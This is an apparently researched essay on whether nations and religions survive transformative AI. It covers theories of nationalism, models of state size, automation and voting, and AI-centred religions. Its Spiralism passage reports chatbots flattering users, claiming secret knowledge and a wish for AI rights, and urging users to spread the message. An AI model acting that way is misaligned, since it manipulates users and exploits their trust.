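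Citizens would have the most influence early in a slow takeoff, while governments still need their taxes and work. They could use that time to secure independent courts, a right to a share of AI revenue, and control over how automated police and soldiers behave. Norway's experience with oil suggests that such institutions can survive sudden wealth if they are already strong. A fast takeoff would leave almost no time to build them.

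People's attachment to a state may not depend on whether it needs them. Kuwait's government had never collected income tax from its citizens, yet when Iraq occupied the country in 1990, many Kuwaitis hid foreigners, secretly distributed food and money, or attacked Iraqi soldiers, and some died for it.

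## What holds a nation together once AI does the work

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, most of its soldiers were Arabic-speaking Muslims, like the Kuwaitis who resisted them. Kuwait had been independent for only 29 years, yet some Kuwaitis thought of themselves as a separate people and risked their lives for their country. Scholars have long disagreed about what turns a population into a nation. Some emphasize industrial work or a shared printed language, which AI could make much less important, while others emphasize memories that predate both.

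### Gellner on work and schooling

In *Industrial Society*, a chapter of *Nations and Nationalism*, the philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner (1983) traced nationalism to the kind of worker that industry needs. Industrial societies depend on growth, which keeps changing which jobs exist. A weaver's son may become a clerk and have to retrain at forty. Such workers need a long general education and then a little special training, much as an army puts all its recruits through the same basic course. Their work is mostly exchanging messages with strangers. Since strangers can't rely on tone or shared acquaintance to understand one another, everyone has to read and write the same standard language.

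Families and villages can't teach all this. Teaching it takes primary schools, secondary schools to educate their teachers, and universities above those. Gellner thought only a state could fund and control this pyramid, and that no political unit too small to support one could function properly. He considered the monopoly of legitimate education more important to a modern state than the monopoly of legitimate violence.

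In *Do nations have navels?*, his half of a 1995 debate at Warwick University, Gellner explained that ordinary people care because someone whose culture differs from that of the surrounding offices, employers and schools is in trouble, and his children will face continual humiliation. A Czech speaker who wanted an office job in nineteenth-century Prague could become more German or campaign for offices that used Czech. In farming societies few people had this problem, and states were usually either much larger than a culture, as the great empires were, or smaller than one.

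If AI does all the work, nobody has to be employable, and the first step of Gellner's explanation no longer applies. An automated tax office could answer people in their own languages, which would remove much of the humiliation. AI models also fit Gellner's description of the industrial worker better than people do. They get long general training followed by short specialized training, and they can exchange explicit written messages with anyone.

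The pressure Gellner described would probably increase before it disappeared. As long as AI destroys some jobs and creates others, people have to retrain more often, and a good general education is worth more.

Even after that, nations might survive, because most of them may have needed industrial work only in order to form. Gellner made a similar point about a nation's ancient past, which he compared to Adam's navel. A navel has no function once it has formed, and Gellner thought a nation could live without an ancient past as easily as Adam could live without a navel.

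The Gulf states offer some evidence. The United Arab Emirates introduced compulsory military service for young men in 2014, and Kuwait brought it back in 2017, partly to strengthen young people's loyalty to the country. Both governments wanted that loyalty even though they could hire foreigners for most of the work, but they also had neighbours to fear. Rulers in a multipolar world would still have that reason to encourage national feeling, but the ruler of a singleton would not.

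Gellner called education a person's most precious investment and thought it gave modern people their identity. If people lived on a share of their country's AI income, citizenship might be worth more to them than any education. By Gellner's reasoning, they should then become attached to whichever state paid them. A Catalan who received a large payment from Madrid would have a reason to oppose independence, unless the richest data centres were in Catalonia.

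### Anderson on print, and what translation changes

Europeans once spoke so many dialects that publishers could not have made money by printing books in each. Benedict Anderson's *Imagined Communities* (1983) describes how publishers combined related dialects into a few printed languages, each with a large market. People who could barely understand one another's speech could then read the same books. They gradually realized that they shared a printed language with millions of other readers, and that everyone else was outside that group.

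Print also slowed language change, which helped nations seem ancient. Modern French readers can follow seventeenth-century prose more easily than the fifteenth-century poet Villon could have followed twelfth-century French. And print gave some ways of speaking more prestige than others. Low German was close enough to printed German to become a mere dialect of it, while Czech was too different.

Anderson's explanation assumes that people will keep speaking different languages. He wrote that there "was and is no possibility of humankind's general linguistic unification". Machine translation removes much of the barrier between languages without unifying them. Policy Innovations' *Globalization of Language Will Muzzle the Nation-State* (2008) uses Anderson's theory to predict that nation states will lose their reason to exist once everyone has a perfect translator in his ear. Pueyo expects national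 identity to weaken for the same reason, whether people use translators or all learn English.

Anderson himself gave the best reply, which is that the Spanish-speaking countries of America share a printed language but are separate nations, as are the English-speaking countries. When most of Ireland left the United Kingdom in 1922, the majority of its people spoke only English. A shared language didn't keep Ireland in the United Kingdom, so understanding Korean is unlikely to make Danes feel Korean.

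AI translation may change nations from within by weakening the need for a common language. The Abbé Grégoire reported in 1794 that at least six million people in France knew no French. Over the next century many Bretons learned French, because someone who spoke only Breton had few opportunities outside Brittany. With a good AI translator, they might not have learned it.

Some governments have understood that a written language can help create a nation. Anderson reports that the Thai government discouraged missionaries from devising scripts and publishing in the languages of its hill peoples, though it hardly cared what those peoples spoke. An AI system could now produce schoolbooks, news and legal advice in such a language without help from missionaries or the government. The smallest peoples may have to wait, since Google's translation service covered only about 240 of the world's roughly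 7,000 languages at the end of 2024. Machine translation could therefore weaken large nations that have absorbed minorities through a common language, and help some of those minorities become nations.

Personalised media threaten a different part of Anderson's account, in which readers belonged together partly because they knew that many others were reading the same things. If an AI writes a separate news bulletin for each person and makes films for an audience of one, people will have less in common to talk about. Social media feeds have differed from user to user for about twenty years, and nationalism has done well in that time. But users still pass the same posts to one another, whereas nobody else has seen a film made for one viewer.

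Governments could also use personalised media to hold a nation together. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A state that controlled every AI assistant in its territory could have them all teach the same national history, in whatever way best persuaded each user.

### Smith on older ties

Anthony Smith, a former student of Gellner's and his opponent in the Warwick debate, thought industry and print explained only half of nationalism. In *Nations and their pasts*, he defines a nation as a named population that shares a historic territory, myths and memories, a mass public culture, a single economy, and common rights and duties. Of these, AI would change the economy most directly, but Smith considered the memories more important, because many modern nations, including France, England and Sweden, grew out of much older ethnic groups.

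Smith pointed out that nationalism arises in rich places like Quebec and poor ones like Eritrea, in growing and declining economies, and both before and after industrialisation. Older traditions also help to explain which peoples become nations. The Greeks, who could look back to Byzantium and classical Athens, developed a powerful nationalism, while the neighbouring Vlachs did not. Nationalists often make demands that bring no obvious material benefit, such as a television channel in their own language or control of a sacred site. A person without a job can care about these things as much as anyone else. Smith did not expect nations to be transcended "in our lifetime", and more than thirty years later they have not been.

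Gellner answered that nations don't need an ancient past, even if they have one, because the Estonians became a nation without one. At the beginning of the nineteenth century, their only name for themselves meant people who lived on the land, which distinguished them from the German and Swedish townsmen and nobles. By 1995 there were about a million Estonians, and their ethnographic museum in Tartu had 100,000 objects, one for every ten of them.

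Estonia is good evidence for Gellner's view of how nations begin, but its later history suggests that nations can survive without economic support. Under Soviet rule, Estonians had strong career reasons to adopt Russian, the common language of the Soviet economy. Most learned some Russian but remained Estonian. They had schools and an enormous song festival in their own language, and in 1991 they regained their independence. Their nation was little more than a century old, yet it had resisted assimilation about as stubbornly as Poland. How old a nation's memories are may therefore matter less than whether people keep teaching them to children.

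AI may soon do much of that teaching. In 2025 Estonia began a programme, planned with OpenAI, to give about 20,000 secondary-school pupils access to AI tools. If such tools eventually replace most lessons, a nation's future will depend partly on who decides what they teach and in which language. They could also make a full education affordable for much smaller peoples. The Faroe Islands, with about 55,000 inhabitants, already have schools and a small university that teach in Faroese. With cheap AI tutors, a people a tenth that size might be able to offer the same in its own language, and Gellner's minimum size for a political unit would fall.

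Smith's approach is less useful for predicting how long nations will last, since some peoples with long memories have disappeared. The original Prussians, for example, gave their name to a German state, but their own language, which was related to Lithuanian, had died out by the early eighteenth century.

### A model of how many states there will be

Even if every nation survives, AI could change how many of them have their own state. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), by the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore, is the best-known attempt to calculate the number of states, which they call "nations".

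In their model, the world's people live evenly spaced along a line of length 1. Where someone lives on the line also represents what he wants from government, so neighbours want similar things. Radax (2009), in *The Number And Size Of Nations Revisited*, gives each person's utility as

*U* = *g*(1 − *al*) + *y* − *t*

Here *g* is the value of public goods, *l* the person's distance from the government, *a* the rate at which distance reduces that value, *y* income and *t* tax. Each government costs a fixed amount *k*, however many people share it.

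If there are *N* equal states, each is 1/*N* long and has its government in the middle. The average person is then 1/(4*N*) from the government, and all the governments together cost *Nk*. Average utility is *g*(1 − *a*/(4*N*)) + *y* − *Nk*. Another state brings government closer to the people but costs another *k*. The gain and the cost balance at the efficient number of states:

*N*\* = ½√(*ga*/*k*)

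Suppose *g* is 400 and both *a* and *k* are 1. The square root of *ga*/*k* is then 20, and the efficient number of states is half that, or 10. If *k* falls to a quarter, *ga*/*k* rises to 1,600, its square root is 40, and the efficient number doubles to 20. Because of the square root, *k* would have to fall to a hundredth of its present value to take the number of states from today's 200 or so to 2,000.

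When people vote on borders, the model gives a higher number of states, √(*ga*/2*k*), or about 14 in the example. Suppose a state splits down the middle and each half puts a government at its own centre. People in the two outer quarters, who make up half the population, are now closer to their government by a quarter of the old state's length. The average gain is an eighth, because people near the old capital are now farther from their government. A majority may therefore vote for a split that leaves the population as a whole worse off.

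This result depends heavily on the assumptions. A review from the Independent Institute notes that it can reverse if the harm from distance rises faster than the distance, since a small group far from the centre may then suffer badly but lack the votes to leave. Radax finds that an evenly spread population is a special case, and that other population patterns can produce quite different results. Real states also differ enormously in size, while those in the basic model are all the same size.

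Fear of war favours larger states. Alesina and Spolaore (2000), in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, add a probability of conflict *p* and an amount *e* each person has at stake. In the symbols used above, the number of states becomes √((*ga* − *pe*)/2*k*). If *pe* rises from 0 to 300 in the example, the number falls from 14 to 7. Larger states spend less per person on defence, and their citizens meet fewer foreigners they could come into conflict with. If *pe* gets close enough to *ga*, only one state remains. The model fits the years after the Cold War, when the danger of a great war fell and several large states broke up.

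AI could change every term, and in either direction.

| Term | Changes that favour more states | Changes that favour fewer states |
|---|---|---|
| *k*, the fixed cost of a government | Automated offices, courts and schools are cheap to run | Every state needs its own advanced AI |
| *a*, the cost of distance | Personalised media drive people's wishes further apart | One state can adapt its services to each person |
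| *g*, the value of public goods | People rely on government for their income | Companies supply what governments supply now |
| *pe*, the danger of conflict | Cheap defences make attacks pointless | Automated factories make conquest more profitable |

The fixed cost could rise sharply for small states. Suppose a state had to spend $10 billion on its own AI model to be safe from foreign pressure. That would cost about $30 per American and more than $7,000 per Estonian. Estonia could share a model with its allies, but would then share control of something very important to its independence.

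Adapting services to each person would work for some public goods but not others. A health service can speak to each patient in their own language, and a school can teach each child a different history. But people in one state still have to share a foreign policy, an army and an immigration law, which are among the things nationalists argue about most.

Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg argue in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration* that small states do well when they can sell to the whole world. More than half of the 191 members of the United Nations in 2005 had fewer people than Massachusetts, according to The Tufts Daily's *Economics of the size of nations* (2005). But Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura report in *Globalization and Political Structure* (2016) that the number of countries fell from 125 to 54 between 1830 and 1914, during the first wave of globalisation. A later version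 of the paper explains that countries first respond to growing trade by getting bigger, and later by forming international unions. If the leading powers restrict trade in AI and chips, a large home market could become more valuable again.

The models also treat what people want as given. Spolaore (2022), in *The Economic Approach to Political Borders*, accepts that political and economic events help shape national identity, so a new border can make people on either side less alike. A vote can settle borders only if the government accepts the result. If rulers no longer need people's consent, a cheaper government may simply leave the rulers with more money, and the number of states may depend mainly on force.

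### Forecasts that nations would fade

Predictions of the nation state's decline are older than today's AI. *The National Imagination* (Balakrishnan, 2016) reports that the historian Eric Hobsbawm ended his 1990 survey of nationalism by describing the nation state as past its peak. Within three years of its publication, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia had broken up, mostly along national lines.

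Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the idea of a singularity, wrote about technologies that would weaken governments and borders. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) he argued that decentralised communications undermine governments that try to control information. The Soviet Union collapsed the next year, which seemed to support him, but China has since built a very effective internet censorship system. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that people would commonly use translating telephones by 2009, which happened roughly a decade later than he expected. Neither technology has yet made people stop wanting nation states, and most of the fifteen states that replaced the Soviet Union claimed to represent a nation.

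James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg made a much bolder forecast in *The Sovereign Individual* (1997). They argued that states grew large when armies could seize factories and tax the people who worked in them. Once wealth consisted of knowledge and digital money, its owners could move it out of governments' reach. Governments would have to compete for rich residents as hotels compete for guests, and the nation state would collapse. An essay on Edge, a discussion website for scientists and scholars, similarly predicts a future in which money escapes taxation and the state "evaporates".

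Some of this has happened. Bitcoin appeared in 2009, and Pueyo lists countries that offer remote workers special visas or low taxes. But taxes in the average OECD country rose slightly, from about 33% of national income in 2000 to about 34% in 2023. In 2021 Pueyo doubted that governments would agree on a minimum tax for large companies, noting that Ireland, Estonia and Hungary had refused to join. All three joined that October, and Ireland introduced a 15% minimum in 2024, although the United States later won an exemption for its own multinationals. El Salvador made bitcoin legal tender in 2021, but in 2025 it stopped requiring businesses to accept it, to meet the terms of an International Monetary Fund loan.

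In his book *The Network State* (2022), the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan makes a more constructive proposal, in which online communities raise money from their members, buy land in many countries and eventually win diplomatic recognition. Schneider, in *Notes on old religion for new network sovereigns*, notices a tension in this plan, because the new states would depend on recognition from the old ones. No government has yet recognised a network state.

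Próspera, a privately run zone on a Honduran island, is one of the projects that people interested in network states have watched most closely. A special law allowed it to have its own regulations and low taxes. Congress repealed that law in 2022, and the Supreme Court declared such zones unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera's backers brought an international claim for almost $11 billion, so their independence from Honduras depended on a treaty between states.

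Schneider, who has lived among Trappist monks, also observes that some monastic orders have lasted for centuries while most secular communes soon disappear. He credits much of this to obedience and shared belief. Network states require less of both, and their members can leave by closing an account. Nations also benefit because nearly all their members join at birth and grow up among other members. A network of ten thousand adults without children or schools has to keep recruiting strangers to last.

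The record so far counts against forecasts of a rapid decline, but it covers technologies much weaker than transformative AI. Davidson and Rees-Mogg also assumed that talented individuals would own the wealth and could carry it abroad. Data centres and robot factories would be much harder to move.

### Whether people without jobs become more nationalist

Davidson and Rees-Mogg's less famous prediction of a nationalist backlash was more accurate. They expected it to be strongest in rich countries and among people whose skills the new economy no longer rewarded. Kurzweil, by contrast, expected public assistance and general prosperity to keep such people politically quiet.

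A job gives people standing as well as money. Someone who loses a job to a machine may value his nationality more, because no machine can take it from him. In a 2009 study of survey data, the economist Moses Shayo found that in most rich democracies, poorer people identified more strongly with their nation than richer people did.

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 West European countries between 1999 and 2015 to test whether automation increases nationalist voting. To measure each voter's exposure to automation, they used age, sex, education and region to estimate which occupations the voter would probably have had before robots were introduced. They did this because automation may already have pushed people out of the jobs most at risk. They then combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how quickly each country adopted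 robots. Voters with greater exposure were more likely to support radical-right parties and were less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018) compared American local labour markets in the 2016 presidential election and found that Donald Trump did better where industry had adopted more robots, even after they allowed for trade and other explanations. They calculated that Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for Hillary Clinton if the use of robots had not grown in the years before the election. A small effect would have been enough to change the result in those states, because Trump won the three by fewer than 80,000 votes in total.

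Both studies are about people exposed to automation, most of whom still had jobs. Zhen Im and colleagues (2019) found that in eleven West European countries, the link between automation risk and radical-right voting was strongest among people who were just managing on their income and so still had something to lose. People who have already lost their jobs may behave differently. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the textile factory had closed and most families had no wage. The villagers had far more free time, but they withdrew from clubs and politics and borrowed only about half as many library books as before.

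German elections in the same period show a similar pattern. Gary King and colleagues (2008) found that the Nazis gained most among people who were poorer because of the Depression but unlikely to become unemployed, such as shopkeepers and small farmers. The unemployed turned disproportionately to the Communists, who appealed to class rather than nation.

This is fairly good evidence that the threat of automation helps nationalist parties while most people still work, but much weaker evidence about a world in which nobody does. Being out of work would carry less shame if everyone's neighbours were too, and people with a generous income might have less to resent. A vote for a radical-right party may also express anger at immigration or at the government, without any new attachment to the nation.

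People who rely on their nation do not necessarily support the state they live in. In Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, 55% of voters chose to stay in the United Kingdom, but Glasgow and Dundee, which had lost much of their industry and had higher unemployment than most of Scotland, voted to leave.

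## Religions after transformative AI

People who lose their jobs to machines can turn to religion as well as to the nation. Religions also need less than states do to survive. The Catholic Church survived the papacy's loss of its territory and army in 1870. A congregation needs a little money, somewhere to meet, and children or converts, and AI would not obviously deprive it of any of these. The greater danger is that people might stop wanting religion.

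People can keep one part of a religion and drop another. Between 1991 and 2008, the share of Russians who called themselves Orthodox Christians rose from 31% to 72%, but the share who went to church at least once a month rose only from 2% to 7%. About seven in ten Danes belong to the national church and pay its tax, though few attend on an ordinary Sunday. According to Chicago Booth's *Where AI Thrives, Religion May Struggle*, Gallup found that the share of Americans who belonged to a church, synagogue or mosque fell from 70% in 1999 to 47% in 2020, yet 81% still told Gallup in 2022 that they believed in God. Religious belief, practice, community and institutions could therefore fare very differently after transformative AI.

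### Whether security weakens religion

The political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart made the best-known argument that prosperity weakens religion. In *Sacred and Secular* (2004), they argued that people who grow up afraid of hunger, disease or violence need the reassurance of religion more than people who grow up secure. In their surveys, 64% of people in farming societies called religion very important, compared with 34% in industrial societies and 20% in the richest ones. The United States is an exception, which they explained partly by its inequality and limited welfare state. They did not expect religion to disappear worldwide, because religious societies have many more children.

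Studies of sudden misfortunes provide some support for this. After the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, more of the people affected gained a religion than lost one, while the rest of New Zealand became less religious. The economist Daniel Chen found that Indonesian families who suffered most in the financial crisis of the late 1990s took up more Koran study. This effect was much weaker where people could borrow money, which suggests belonging to a mosque was partly a form of insurance.

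If Norris and Inglehart are right that insecurity makes people more religious, AI could strengthen religion before weakening it. People would feel less secure as they lost their jobs. Later, income from AI would make them feel secure only if their rulers could not cut off that income at will.

The argument has trouble explaining the Gulf states. In 2009 more than 90% of people in Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates told Gallup that religion was important in their daily lives, compared with 17% of Swedes. Norris and Inglehart would expect religion to decline only after a delay, since people form their values when young and the oil money is fairly recent. But many Kuwaiti adults in 2009 had grown up with free health care and very little poverty, and they were still religious.

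Polls may exaggerate how religious the Gulf states are. Leaving Islam is a crime in some of them, so people have a reason to give the expected answer. Gulf governments also pay for mosques and teach Islam in every public school. The Gulf states are good evidence that a rich society can stay religious for two generations when the state, families and schools all encourage it, but weaker evidence about what people would choose without that encouragement.

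### Robots and the decline of religion

Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* that robots and AI weaken religion in a way that wealth and ordinary science do not. People have long asked gods for help with problems they could not solve themselves, such as illness or bad harvests. Jackson and colleagues think people see AI as almost supernatural, so it competes with gods more directly than a new drug does. They tested this in five studies.

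| People studied | Measure of automation | Measure of religion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 million people in 68 countries, 2006–2019 | Industrial robots in the country | Whether religion is important in daily life | Fell about 3% a decade where there were many robots, hardly changed where there were few |
| More than 1 million people in 110 US metropolitan areas, 2008–2016 | Growth in industrial robots, 2010–2015 | Importance of religion | Fell about 3% a decade where growth was high, with no clear change where it was low |
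| 69,021 New Zealanders, 2009–2020 | Importance of programming in the person's occupation | Belief in God | Odds of belief 45% lower with one standard deviation more programming |
| 238 workers at an Indonesian factory, over three weeks | Exposure to AI at work | Religious feeling and practice in the past week | Correlation of −0.24 |
| 1,400 people in an experiment | Reading about advances in AI or in other sciences | How far each advance raised or lowered religious conviction | 0.71 points lower for AI |

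The first two studies accounted for several other explanations, including income, but they can't show that robots caused the decline. Countries with ageing workforces tend to adopt more robots, and these countries may have fewer children partly because they are less religious. The decline in religion could also lead to more automation, because religious people may be slower to adopt it. Jackson and colleagues found that they like automation less than others do.

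The New Zealand study followed the same people for years, which is a stronger design. Its 45% lower odds would turn an even chance of believing in God into about 35%. Most of this difference could be due to the kind of person who becomes a programmer, since among 5,542 people who took part at least six times, the odds of belief fell by only about 2% when the same person's work involved more programming. Programming is also a poor stand-in for AI, because a web developer in 2012 might hardly have used AI.

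The Indonesian workers were mostly Muslim, so the pattern is not limited to Christians. A correlation of −0.24 means exposure to AI accounted for about 6% of the variation in religiosity. The result held after controlling for the workers' initial religiosity, but the study covered only three weeks and did not randomly assign exposure to AI.

Only the experiment used random assignment, so it is the best evidence that AI itself has an effect. The difference was 1.05 points among religious people and close to zero among the rest. But right after people read about each advance, the researchers asked them directly whether it had changed their conviction. Someone who says that ChatGPT has shaken his faith may still go to church as usual.

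None of the studies involved a society in which AI does most of the work. Even if religion declined by 3% a decade for a century, a country where 60% of people now call it important would end up at 30% if the 3% means percentage points, or about 44% if it means a proportional decline. Jackson and colleagues don't predict that religion will die out, and they note that some regions are becoming more religious.

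### Needs that abundance might not meet

In 1985, the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge argued that people turn to gods for things nobody else can supply, above all an escape from death. On this view, AI would weaken a religion only by supplying what its members wanted from it. If AI cured every illness, people would have little reason to pray for a cure, but they might still want forgiveness or hope to see a dead child again.

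AI has also started to compete with clergy in giving personal guidance. *The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Shipley notes that people now ask AI why suffering occurs and what gives their lives meaning, which they might once have asked a priest. But a priest can also introduce a lonely person to the rest of the congregation. Chatbots could therefore take over much of the clergy's role in giving advice while doing little to replace the community.

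People who stopped ageing would still die eventually. If accidents and violence killed one in 2,000 of them each year, they would live for 2,000 years on average. Death might even seem worse to people who had more years to lose.

Long lives could also help religions keep their members. In many Western countries, religion declines mainly because children are less religious than their parents, and the parents then die. If the parents lived for centuries, the decline would be much slower. But leaders might also stay in office for centuries, which would make it harder for a religion to change its teachings.

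### Communities that already live without much paid work

Israel's Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, offer some idea of how a religion might fare when its members don't need jobs. There are about 1.4 million of them, and only a little over half of the men do paid work. Many of the others study religious texts full time, while their families live on wives' wages, donations and state payments. Haredim respect a man more for his learning than for his salary. Haredi women have more than six children on average, and the Haredi population grows by about 4% a year. At that rate, it doubles every 18 years.

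The example of Israel's Haredim suggests that a religion can give people status and something to do without employment. Their dependence on other Israelis' taxes causes a great deal of resentment, but AI revenue could support such a life without taxing anyone's wages. Their schools, marriages and strict rules matter as much as their free time, since the unemployed villagers of Marienthal also had plenty of time and became less active in almost everything.

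People who expect religions to persist often point out that they have outlived empires, but a religion can survive conquest and later shrink because of how its members marry and have children. Zoroastrianism was the official religion of Persia until Arab armies conquered the country in the seventh century, and it still exists. But the number of Parsis, the Zoroastrians of India, fell from about 114,000 in 1941 to 57,000 in 2011. They have few children, don't usually accept converts, and have often excluded the children of women who marry outsiders.

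A religion can also lose a population for good when parents stop passing it on. Albania banned all religion in 1967, but many people returned to mosques and churches after the ban ended in 1990. In eastern Germany, where the communist government discouraged religion without banning it, most people had no religion by 1990, and few have returned since.

### Whether a machine could belong

A religion that meets apparently conscious machines will have to decide whether they can join. Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi considered a similar question around 1700, when he asked whether a golem, a man-like creature brought to life from clay, could count towards a minyan, the ten adults that Jewish communal prayer requires. He decided that it could not, but rabbis have disagreed about whether a robot could.

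Christian churches have mostly been firmer. Catholic law allows only human beings to be baptised, and Southern Baptists denied in a 2019 statement that any technology could have human worth or moral agency. Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power* quotes Pope Leo XIV as writing that AI systems have no body or moral conscience and don't feel joy or pain. Emulations of Catholics would be a harder case for the Church, since they would remember being baptised.

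Some Buddhists have been more open. The Dalai Lama has said that a consciousness might be reborn in a computer. At Kodaiji temple in Kyoto, priests regard a preaching robot called Mindar as a form of Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion, though not all visitors agree. Mindar only recites what people programmed it to say, so it is very different from a machine that asks to join a religion.

Churches might split over whether to baptise robots, as religions have over much smaller questions. A church that refused might lose families who consider a robot one of their own, while agreeing might drive away members who find the idea absurd or blasphemous. A church that baptised robots would also need some way to tell whether a robot believed anything, and rules about robots voting if it elects its leaders.

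### Copies, souls and the afterlife

*Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), by the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican, criticises the idea that a person's self-awareness is information that could be moved to something more durable than flesh. It calls the search for immortality through technology naive and arrogant. Long life by itself is less of a problem for Christian doctrine. Methuselah lives for 969 years in Genesis, and a Christian who lived as long could still expect death and judgement.

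Copying is more difficult. A married man might have himself copied and then die, leaving a copy with his memories. A Catholic who believes that God creates each soul directly could say that the man has gone to judgement and that the copy is either a new person or not a person. His widow would then be free to remarry, even if the copy insisted that it was her husband. Identical twins are a partial precedent, because one embryo becomes two people and Catholics believe that each has a soul, although neither twin remembers having been the other.

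Buddhists may find copying easier to accept, since most schools deny that anyone has a permanent self. An ancient Buddhist dialogue compares rebirth to lighting one lamp from another, where nothing passes between the lamps. One lamp can also light two others. Buddhists would still have to work out what happens to karma, the moral consequences of a person's acts, when two people remember committing the same crime.

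None of these puzzles has to destroy a religion. Christians have argued for centuries about how Christ's divine and human natures relate, and they still disagree. But such questions can divide an institution if they affect marriages, funerals or who may become a priest.

### Whether people would worship a superintelligence

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence, warns that people may look to AI for a meaning they can find only in God. It describes putting an artefact in God's place as idolatry, and adds that AI may be more seductive than older idols because it at least appears to speak. It argues that people who worshipped AI would be worshipping humanity, since humans made it and trained it on their own work.

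People might worship a superintelligence even though it would not be God as Jews, Christians and Muslims understand him. It would not have created the universe, and someone could presumably destroy its computers. But people have worshipped much less powerful beings, such as the Roman emperors, who had temples even though everyone knew they were mortal. That practice faded within a few generations after the emperors became Christian. Worship of an AI might likewise depend on its power, so it would be less likely to fade if the AI never lost that power.

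How many people worshipped the AI would depend heavily on how it behaved. An AI that told people every day that it was not a god would probably attract fewer worshippers than one that claimed to be divine, though some people would interpret the denials as modesty.

Muslim authorities have been more concerned with who may give religious rulings. In August 2025, Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state body that issues fatwas, held a conference in Cairo for muftis from many countries. They discussed how muftis should learn to use AI and rejected the idea that it could replace them. A mufti is supposed to consider the circumstances of the person who asks and to answer to God for the ruling, and it isn't clear that a machine can answer to God. Muslims can easily ignore this advice, because a chatbot will answer a question about fasting at any hour.

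### Religions built around AI

People have already started religions around AI, though reliable figures for their size are rare. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future to worship a future AI. He closed it in 2020 and gave its remaining funds, about $175,000, to charity. When he revived the idea in 2023, he said a couple of thousand people were interested.

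Spiralism had no founder. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*, a user would have a long, personal conversation with a chatbot and then ask what it believed. The chatbot would say, as if in confidence, that it wanted rights for AI and knew secrets of the universe, often with images of spirals, and would ask the user to spread the message. The movement grew quickly in spring 2025, after OpenAI released a very flattering version of its GPT-4o model. The AI researcher Adele Lopez estimated that there were about 10,000 cases at one point that year. Jacobs (2026), in *Spiralism*, reports the figure as accounts rather than cases, and neither is a count of committed believers. Jacobs also cites a psychiatrist who doubts that Spiralism is a real religion or sect.

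Followers of Robotheism believe they have awakened a god inside their chatbots. The Link's *Social (Cult)ure* describes their belief in an "Eternal Code" beneath creation and warns that AI can produce endless sermons and adapt the revelation to each user. It gives no membership figures.

*Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) describes Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion that AI agents appeared to invent on Moltbook, a social network for such agents. Moltbook had 1.5 million accounts within four days of its launch in January 2026. This is the largest number connected with an AI religion, but it is misleading because it counts every account on the site. The security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind those accounts.

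A small movement will not necessarily fail. Rodney Stark estimated that early Christianity grew by about 40% a decade. At that rate, 10,000 Spiralists would need about 270 years to grow to 80 million, or 1% of the people now alive. AI might recruit people much faster than missionaries on foot did.

Keeping an AI religion's believers together would be harder. If each believer receives a private revelation, two believers may have little in common, and a software update can change or remove the prophet. The International Theological Commission has a similar worry that online religion in general lets people choose whatever suits them without belonging to a community. A successful AI religion would probably need what older ones have, including a shared text, regular meetings and a way to raise children in the faith.

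### How much time doctrine would have

Leo XIII published *Rerum Novarum*, his encyclical on industrial workers, in 1891, more than a century after the industrial revolution began. Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo breaks new ground with encyclical on AI* (2026) contrasts this delay with Leo XIV, who has addressed AI while most people are only beginning to think about it. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) describes humanity as choosing between a new Tower of Babel and a city where God and people live together. Where Peter Is' *Leo's First Encyclical* reports that he set up a Vatican commission on AI a few days before publishing the encyclical. Religious practice can change even faster. In February 2026, the Vatican arranged AI translation for people attending Mass.

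Careful doctrine can take years to write. The International Theological Commission discussed *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* from 2022 to 2025 and published it in 2026. *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* describes AI with general human abilities as still far off and expects it to depend on future quantum processors, although AI companies have made most of their progress with ordinary chips. A slow takeoff would leave time to correct such a judgement, but in a fast one a doctrinal question could become urgent before a committee had agreed on a first draft of its answer.

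Religions without a central authority could respond sooner than the Catholic Church. One rabbi or Baptist congregation can accept a robot while another refuses, and others can see what happens. But these religions may each end up with many incompatible answers, while the Catholic Church has a better chance of giving a single answer.

Even slow change can favour new movements if an established church is badly organised. Creating a new parish in industrial England often took an act of Parliament, while Methodist preachers could start speaking in a field. Methodist membership grew from under 100,000 around 1790 to about half a million by 1850.

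Judaism shows that an old religion can also survive a sudden break. In AD 70 Roman soldiers destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem, the only place where most Jews believed they could offer sacrifices. Over the next few generations, rabbis built a form of Judaism around prayer, study and law, which could continue anywhere. They could draw on existing synagogues and scholarship. Christianity, then a small Jewish movement, spread through the Roman Empire during the same period.

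European colonisation was another sudden break for many peoples. In Melanesia it led to cargo cults, whose followers expected ships or aircraft to bring them the goods that foreigners had. Most of these movements stayed small or disappeared, and the great majority of Papua New Guineans are now Christians. Many adopted the religion of the powerful newcomers, who also ran most of the schools. After a fast takeoff, AI systems might run the schools, and the religion they taught could have the best prospects.

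## Group loyalty in altered, copied and artificial minds

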